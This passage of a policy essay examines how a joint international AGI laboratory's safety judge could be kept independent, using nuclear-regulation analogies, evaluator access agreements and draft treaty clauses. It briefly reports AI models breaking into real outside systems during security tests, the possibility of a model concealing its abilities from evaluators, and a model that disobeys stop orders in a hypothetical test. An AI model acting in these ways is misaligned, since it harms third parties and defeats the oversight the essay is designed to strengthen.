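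Existing governments could also judge the laboratory's safety. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes a single AI company owned by investors from around the world and subject to the law of the country where it is based. If that country were the United States, the US government could block a product or shut down work on more advanced models. ITER is in a similar position under French law. The host government would not be neutral, because it would gain tax revenue and prestige from the company, but an accident could also harm its own people.

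*AGI Governance through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes giving more parties the power to stop a project. One organisation would control most of the world's advanced computing and coordinate AI development, but individual states could also monitor the work and halt it if it became dangerous. In extreme cases a state could act alone. The organisation would struggle to hide a bad result from so many states, but a government that feared losing its influence might call a safe project dangerous.

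Some proposed oversight bodies would have no laboratory of their own to defend. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, calls for an international body to monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a much smaller body, a panel that would publicly judge whether AI companies have given real answers about when they would stop and who would decide. No company being judged could have a seat. But the panel would not test models or certify that they were safe, so its independence would mainly be from companies whose private evidence it had not seen.

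### How the pressures compare

The IAEA has staked its reputation on nuclear technology, but it owns no power reactors. A joint laboratory would have tens of billions of euros, and perhaps far more, invested in its own programme. Belfield estimated that the largest training runs could require hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. ITER accepted years of delay for repairs after a French regulator had stopped the welding. A laboratory that judged its own safety would have to impose such a delay on itself. Its leaders might still be able to present halting a model as a success, particularly at MAGIC, whose main purpose would be safety. That would be easiest in the early years, before member states relied on the results.

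States would join largely for the medical breakthroughs and economic gains, which Hausenloy and colleagues expect to persuade governments to give up advanced AI projects of their own. The IAEA makes the same bargain, offering technology in return for restraint. But when the IAEA's Board finds one country in breach, the others keep their projects, whereas if a sole laboratory found its main model unsafe, every member would have to wait, including the governments that voted on its budget. Those governments would have more reason to be careful than a company's shareholders do, since an accident could harm their citizens. But elected leaders may also want results from their spending before the next election.

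Career concerns would also be a stronger influence. If only one laboratory in the world may build advanced AI, a safety tester who falls out with its management cannot move to a competitor. MAGIC would use non-compete clauses to keep former staff from working on similar projects, so a tester who left might find no other job in the field. Inspectors at Japan's old nuclear regulator could at least move elsewhere in their ministry. MAGIC would also try to hire the world's leading experts, which would leave fewer qualified people outside to review its work. CERN had the same difficulty finding particle physicists with no stake in its collider.

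MAGIC's plans for secrecy go well beyond anything at CERN. Scientists would work in separate compartments and could be imprisoned for breaking their non-disclosure agreements. MAGIC would have good reason for this secrecy, since a trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. But secrecy also keeps out critics. Belfield, who favours strict security, blames secrecy in part for the Cold War panics in which Americans wrongly believed they were falling behind in bombers and missiles. When CERN published its argument that the collider was safe, an outsider posted objections within weeks. Outsiders could not challenge a safety argument that MAGIC kept secret.

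Petropoulos and colleagues would make openness the rule, and a research programme could be ended for hiding information without a clear security reason. This is sensible for most of a laboratory's work, but the security reasons for secrecy would be strongest for the most dangerous models, where outside criticism would be most valuable.

The biggest difference from the IAEA is who controls the evidence. After Chernobyl, doctors in Belarus had their own patients and tumour records, so they could publish what they saw whether or not the IAEA agreed. With an unreleased AI model, the laboratory would hold the weights, the test records and the computers needed to run it, so no outside body could repeat the tests without the laboratory's permission.

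Outside evaluators already depend on the industry for access to models and computing. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), AI companies give safety researchers credits to use their models, and cloud companies run programmes for academics. The same paper describes a joint test in 2025 for which Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated data into Kiswahili. Such work can reveal dangers that testers in California would miss, but an institute may be unable to run even excellent tests on a model that its developer keeps private.

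### What the laboratory would gain and lose without rivals

A laboratory with a worldwide monopoly would have more time, because it could hold back a model for a year without anyone overtaking it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that trying to reach AGI first risks "a race to the bottom on safety practices". Miotti complains that AI companies' safety policies let them drop their precautions if they think a competitor is being reckless, and a monopoly would have no such excuse. Forethought thinks that even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be "hugely valuable".

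Only a worldwide monopoly would bring the full benefit, though. Belfield considers a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable", so the laboratory he proposes would still have a powerful rival. Forethought would invite China to join, but not as a founding member. To get decisively ahead, its project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would speed up AI development. Until its lead was secure, such a laboratory would be racing with more money than any company has now.

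These plans also tend to overlook that competitors have the skill to find flaws in one another's models and a good reason to point them out. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that companies test one another's models and cites a trial in which OpenAI and another leading company, Anthropic, did so. A single laboratory would lose this check. Hausenloy and colleagues consider splitting MAGIC into a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. That might preserve some useful disagreement, but it would make secrets harder to protect.

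### Companies and governments that already do both

AI companies already judge the safety of their own models. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. No company wants to publish that about a product it sells, so the report is good evidence that a developer can criticise its own work. Anthropic also found that the models had not tried to conceal what they did in those cases. That finding may well be right, but it is more reassuring than the first, and outsiders would need the company's records to check it.

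One such report cannot show how often companies find problems and stay silent. Anthropic also had reasons to be open that a secret laboratory might not have. The owners of the affected systems could have gone public themselves, and customers who lost trust could have switched to a competitor.

Governments have also begun to combine promotion and oversight of AI. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and helps European organisations develop and adopt AI. The Commission's power to fine the developers of these models dates only from August 2026, so there is little record yet of what happens when the two tasks conflict.

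The European plan for a joint laboratory could make the conflict worse. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest giving the Commission a seat on the laboratory's political board, with a deciding vote when the member countries tie. The Commission would then help run a laboratory whose models its own AI Office might have to regulate.

In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre tests models for security risks, but it is also meant to defend American companies against foreign rules the government considers excessive. That September the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones, and the Commerce Secretary presented this as a sign of American dominance. The tests may have been sound, but a body that helps its own country's industry compete has a reason to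 look harder for faults in foreign models than in domestic ones.

Britain's equivalent shows how a government can influence a safety evaluator by changing its mandate, without overruling any of its findings. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the UK AI Safety Institute's mandate changed twice in 15 months, moving from AI safety in general towards national security, and that Parliament has questioned its independence. The paper still rates the institute's accountability as adequate because it publishes its evaluations and shares its testing software. But a narrower mandate may leave some dangers outside the institute's work, even if its evaluations remain honest.

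### A failed test before a promised release

Suppose a joint laboratory has promised to deliver a new model to its member states on 1 June for medical research. Its safety rules require staff to run 100 simulated tasks in which they order the model to stop, and the model must stop every time. On 10 May, it fails to stop in three of them.

The staff can think of innocent explanations. Perhaps the orders were unclear, or the simulation had a bug. They reword the orders, retrain the model slightly and run the test again. This is reasonable, because tests do have faults. But imagine that none of the changes work and the model still disobeys 3% of the time. Its chance of passing a single run is:

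0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048, or about 5%

If the staff can adjust and retest up to ten times and stop as soon as the model passes, the chance that it passes at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.048)¹⁰ ≈ 0.39, or 39%

The model would be as dangerous as before, but it would have a good chance of approval even though nobody had lied. An outside tester who ran the 100 tasks once would have about a 95% chance of catching the problem.

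Now suppose everyone accepts that the failure is real, but nobody knows how much it matters. A three-month delay would do 1 unit of harm, mainly because patients would wait longer for new treatments, and a release that went wrong would do 100. A judge who considered only these harms would delay the model if the chance of the release going wrong was above 1%, since 1% of 100 is 1.

The laboratory's leaders would have more to lose from a delay. Governments would be angry, the next budget might shrink, and the director could be dismissed. If these things mattered to the leaders as much as another 9 units, they would delay the model only if the chance of disaster was above 10%. They would therefore disagree with the neutral judge only when the risk was between 1% and 10%, and three failures in 100 tasks could easily leave experts with an estimate in that range.

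The outcome would depend on who made the decision:

| Plan | Who would decide on the release | What they could lose by waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIC, in Hausenloy and colleagues | Not stated, so probably its own staff | Their schedule and the members' goodwill |
| CERN for AI, in Petropoulos and colleagues | Member governments, with advice from experts they appoint | Results from their own investment |
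| Intelsat for AGI, in Forethought | Governments that own shares | Profits in proportion to their shares |
| Allied partnership, in Belfield | Mainly the US government, though regulators might be able to refuse | Early access and a lead over China |

In the last three plans, many of the governments deciding whether to release the model would also be waiting for it. Petropoulos and colleagues foresee part of this problem. They expect that the laboratory might have to change how it is governed "under tremendous pressure", and they want it to agree in advance on what would trigger extra checks. Such rules would help if they also limited retesting.

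*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) advises a government-run project to keep the option of turning away from rapid development if the evidence suggests it cannot be done safely. Promising a release date before the tests are finished makes that option harder to use.

### The case for letting the builders judge

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that checking a finished model may be too late, because an AI system could become dangerous during training. Someone has to watch the training and be able to stop it, and the builders are already there. They can also design a system to be limited and understandable from the start, whereas an inspector who sees only the finished system can only ask for fixes. The American consultants of 1946 made a similar argument for having nuclear inspectors do research and run plants.

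An outside judge might also lack access and skill. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) puts safety research and the monitoring of standards in separate institutions from AI development. But it warns that a separate safety project might not get adequate access to models, and that it might not be worth drawing safety researchers away from the leading laboratories. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that a model may be able to conceal its abilities from the people evaluating it, a difficulty that reactors do not present. The engineers who trained the model and can study its internal workings are more likely to notice this than outsiders who can only ask it questions.

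These are good reasons for builders to test their own models and for outside testers to work inside the laboratory during training, but much weaker reasons to give builders the final decision. ITER's engineers know their machine better than anyone, but the French regulator could still stop them. Belfield suggests that regulators could approve a training run before it starts and that independent evaluators could test the model during training. The US Atomic Energy Commission had plenty of access and skill, but it still moved money from reactor safety research to its favourite project.

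The problem of maintaining regulators' expertise is harder to solve. France's nuclear regulator had gained experience with ordinary power reactors before it assessed ITER. Government institutes can now learn about AI by testing models from several companies. If a single laboratory took over all advanced development, the institutes could learn only from that laboratory, which would also be trying to hire their best people. After a few years, they might no longer know enough to challenge its explanations. Japan's old nuclear regulator had much the same difficulty with TEPCO.

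## How could an AI safety judge be kept independent?

The states behind a joint AI laboratory could give the final decision on safety to an outside judge, as ITER's partners did when they accepted French nuclear law. But an outside judge can still be weak. Japan's old Nuclear Safety Commission was separate from the economics ministry, yet it let the utilities draft its reasoning. A judge's independence depends on who pays it, what it may see and publish, and whether its decisions are binding.

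### A separate body, its money and its staff

A safety department inside the laboratory would be cheap, and its staff could see a training run go wrong on the day it happened. But its head would report to the laboratory's director, who could overrule a warning or move the department's money elsewhere, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did with reactor safety research. The director would not have these powers over a separate legal body, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission after 1974. But that body would learn about problems later, and engineers may be guarded with people who can refuse them a permit. The states could set up both, with the department running most of the tests and the separate body making the decision.

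Governments can weaken a separate body by underfunding it. The IAEA's safeguards have some protection because every member must pay towards them, while WHO, which relies mostly on voluntary contributions, had very few radiation experts left by 2011. A safety judge should therefore be funded by compulsory contributions set several years ahead.

If the judge were funded by a percentage of the laboratory's budget, it would have a stake in the laboratory's growth, which is the problem the judge is meant to solve. The European plan for a "CERN for AI" would cost at least €30 billion over three years, so a 5% levy would give the judge about €500 million a year. If the judge halted the main project and governments then halved the laboratory's budget, the judge would lose €250 million a year. A fixed sum would avoid this, though governments may resent paying for a full staff of inspectors while there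 is little to inspect.

Inspectors may also be lenient with an organisation they might later work for. Japan's 2012 reform limits the return of regulatory staff to ministries that promote nuclear power. By contrast, Article VI of the 1959 agreement between WHO and the IAEA commits them to avoid competing for staff and to "facilitate interchange of personnel", temporarily or permanently. That suits two organisations that both need radiation doctors, but it would be a bad rule for a laboratory and its inspectors.

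Barring inspectors from joining the laboratory for three years after they leave the judge would remove most of the temptation to favor a future employer. But if only one laboratory in the world built advanced AI, the ban would shut former inspectors out of the field, and many good researchers would refuse to become inspectors. The states would probably have to keep paying former inspectors during the ban.

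Friendships are harder to regulate. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has admitted that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). It also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside. That may be right, but the same rules would exclude many of the people who understand the models best.

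### What the judge may see, study and publish

IAEA inspectors found Iraq's hidden enrichment programme only after they gained the right to go anywhere. The equivalent for an AI judge would be the right to run its own tests on any model, read the training records and the logs of how staff use models internally, and talk to staff in private.

Even an evaluator with generous access can miss something. At a conference in October 2026, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said that repeating a test may require the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that an evaluator who tests only the model may overlook what the surrounding software enables it to do. Wide access also increases the security risk, because a spy could recruit any inspector who can reach the weights.

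Access is of limited use if the laboratory chooses the questions. The International Chernobyl Project and the IAEA's review of Fukushima's treated water both kept largely to what the host government had asked. A judge should be able to start a study without anyone's request or consent. WHO's 2013 assessment of the cancer risks from Fukushima, which Japan's environment ministry disliked, is a good model. For AI, such studies would take computing time and staff hours that the laboratory's researchers want for themselves, so the treaty would need to reserve some of both. The drafters should also leave out another promise in Article VI of the 1959 agreement, to avoid "competitive or overlapping facilities", because a judge that cannot repeat the laboratory's tests has to trust the results it is given.

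The right to publish protects against a repeat of WHO's 1995 Chernobyl conference, where most of the papers went unpublished. In 1957, Congress required the American reactor panel's licensing reports to be made public. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the public needs the evidence as well as the verdict. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so they cannot yet audit a company against a standard as an accountant would. They need to see one another's evidence to develop that standard. Sharing evidence matters even more when a laboratory has a monopoly, because nobody else would have similar models to study.

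Some delay in publishing is reasonable. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, follows the custom in computer security of telling the developer about security holes before telling the public. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security holes that criminals could exploit and a developer could fix from flaws in a model's behaviour. Without such a distinction, a laboratory could call any embarrassing result a security matter.

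### The power to stop work, and a second judge

The American reactor panel could only advise, but the French regulator could make ITER stop welding. A joint laboratory could have similar hold points before it starts a much larger training run, before its own staff begin to rely on a new model, and before release. If each review took up to 90 days, all three could add nine months to a project. States might accept that delay if the laboratory had no rivals, but they would be much less likely to if China or a private company were close behind.

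The judge also needs a way to enforce a refusal. CERN's critics lost in a Swiss court because CERN has legal immunity, so the treaty would have to waive the laboratory's immunity on safety matters. Belfield suggests that governments could allow access to large numbers of advanced chips only to developers that submit to oversight. If the judge issued permits for computing, it could enforce a refusal by withholding one. It would then need to know how the chips were being used, which is difficult if the laboratory runs the data centre.

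A second judge with a different task might catch dangers the first was not looking for. WHO's 1999 iodine advice, for instance, was more protective of children than the international safety standards. For AI, one body could assess whether a model might escape human control, while a health body could study how released models affect their users.

Two judges would also raise more false alarms. Suppose each wrongly blocks one safe model in ten, and either can stop a release. If their errors are independent, the share of safe models they block is:

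1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or 19%

Letting the second body study models and publish its findings, but not block approval, would avoid most of this drawback. Its findings could still make it hard for the first judge to approve a model without explaining why.

### The terms AI companies offered in 2026

AI companies have begun to try parts of this. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Altman's promise came after details emerged about an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own AI systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

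Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work. The company said it could not make all its safety information public, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it would let outsiders see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR; Transluce; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models.

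The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) describes Anthropic's terms in detail in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The clearest accounts of OpenAI's terms are by two of the assessors, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and by Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

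| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk staff, except customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
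| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing learned from staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
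| What the evaluator may reveal | What access it really had | How redactions affected its conclusions | What it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask for a delay in publication. Its September principles for assessors already included time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

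METR at Anthropic has the best terms of the three. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms, and at the lowest of its three levels, the company chooses what evaluators see and must approve what they publish. OpenAI's programme drew more criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

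The limit on internal models is serious because a dangerous model could do harm inside a company before any release, and the public would not hear about it from Transluce. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over access and redaction. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, but it belongs to the same organisation.

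METR's reports show how such rights work in practice. In a joint exercise in February and March 2026, the companies still had to approve which non-public information METR could disclose. On 20 October METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report under old terms that gave the company a veto, which it did not use. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards. It also doubted that the company's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. In November METR partly disagreed with another section of the report, finding it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

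METR was therefore free to contradict the company in public, but readers often could not check its reasoning. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR published its main conclusions and a list of the important evidence it could not discuss. That is far better than publishing nothing, but the public must still rely on METR's judgement, as Cotra feared.

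Evaluators' funding is another weak point. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, directly for similar work. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments, but neither source exists yet. Goodfire's possible conflict of interest is an acquisition. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that might receive another offer has a reason not to offend the buyer.

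None of the published terms gives an evaluator the power to stop a training run or a release. Gyges's most important objection is that Anthropic can take back whatever authority METR has. OpenAI can do the same with its assessors, so a joint laboratory could learn more from these agreements about how to give evaluators access than about how to give them authority.

### How far official plans go

Three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative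 Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

The Commerce Department is an unfortunate choice because it exists largely to promote American business. A regulator there would resemble Japan's old nuclear regulator, which was part of the economics ministry. If the United States also owned most of a joint laboratory, as Forethought proposes, its government would be judging its own investment.

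International plans are much vaguer. On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), and neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). The framework would be backed by independent oversight, which governments have yet to design.

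Scientists from China and the West had already made more definite recommendations at a meeting in Venice, which Gardels reprints in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. For the most capable models, states could require independent experts to approve a developer's safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe) before further training or release. Auditors would have access to staff, systems and records. Independent funds for safety research would eventually grow to a third of spending on AI research and development. The recommendations give much less detail on who would appoint the experts.

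### Rewriting the 1959 agreement

Three clauses of the WHO–IAEA agreement would need to change before a laboratory and its safety judge could use it. The consultation clause obliges each side only to consult the other and seek agreement. A version for AI might read:

> The laboratory shall notify the judge before it starts a training run above the agreed size, relies on a new model internally, or releases one. It shall not proceed without the judge's written approval. The judge shall approve or refuse, with reasons, within 90 days, and may extend this period once by 90 days. The judge may study any of the laboratory's work without its consent. The laboratory may comment on a study, but its comments do not suspend the study.

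The 1959 agreement gave both sides the same duties because both were UN organisations with their own programmes. In this case only the laboratory builds anything dangerous, so only the laboratory needs permission. The deadline, which the 1959 agreement lacked, protects the laboratory from a judge that never decides. A model is not approved if the deadline passes without a decision, so the laboratory still has to make its case, as ITER did. An understaffed judge might refuse models just because it ran out of time, which is another reason to fund it properly.

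The confidentiality clause lets whoever holds information refuse to share it on grounds vague enough to cover almost any embarrassing test result. The new clause might read:

> The laboratory shall give the judge every model, record and test result the judge requests, including all failed tests, and shall let its staff speak to the judge in private. The judge may publish its findings, and nobody may remove its conclusion. The laboratory may ask the judge to omit model weights, security details, personal data, or instructions that could help someone cause mass harm. It may also ask for up to 60 days to repair a flaw that outsiders could exploit before the findings are published. If the judge disagrees with a request, an arbitrator whom neither side appointed shall decide within 14 days.

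The clause covers failed tests because a laboratory could otherwise retest a model until it passes and show the judge only the final pass. Anthropic makes the final decision on what METR must redact, while this clause gives that decision to an arbitrator, whom the president of the International Court of Justice might appoint. The clause would make some governments more reluctant to share secrets with the laboratory because the judge could see them. It would also make the judge's offices a target for spies.

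The 1959 termination clause lets either organisation leave if the two cannot agree on a revision. That is fair between equals, but a laboratory could use it to get rid of a judge after a bad verdict. The replacement might read:

> Neither the laboratory nor the judge may end this agreement. The member states may end it by a three-quarters vote, with two years' notice. The laboratory's permission to train and release new models ends on the day the agreement ends, unless another judge with the same powers has taken over.

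Most disputes over a single model should last less than two years, so states could not get that model sooner by dismissing the judge. The last sentence means that the laboratory would lose more than the judge if the agreement ended. The size of the majority required for dismissal also matters, because in Forethought's draft treaty the nine founding countries would hold 67% of the votes, enough to dismiss the judge by themselves under a two-thirds rule but not under a three-quarters rule.

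These clauses would make it harder to persuade governments to join the treaty. When governments negotiated the IAEA's Statute in the 1950s, they cut back inspection to win more members. In any similar negotiation over AI, the states with the most AI expertise would have the most bargaining power.

### Both bodies may answer to the same states

The governments that own the laboratory would probably also appoint the judge's leaders and approve its budget. Separate offices and staff cannot protect the judge if those governments want the same answer from both bodies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was separated from nuclear promotion, but President Trump still dismissed one of its members.

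Adding judges does not solve this. Suppose each judge misses a real danger 20% of the time. Two judges working independently would both miss it only 4% of the time. Now suppose that in one case out of ten the member states want the model badly enough to make every judge give way. The chance that both judges let the danger through is:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 0.136, or about 14%

A third judge lowers it to about 11%, but adding more can't bring it below 10% while the same governments control all the judges.

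The states that own the laboratory could reduce their shared influence over the judge by letting other countries choose most of its board. Those countries would gain less from an early release, and an accident could still harm their people. But they might delay a safe model to bargain for a share of its benefits, and the governments paying for the laboratory may refuse to give outsiders that power.
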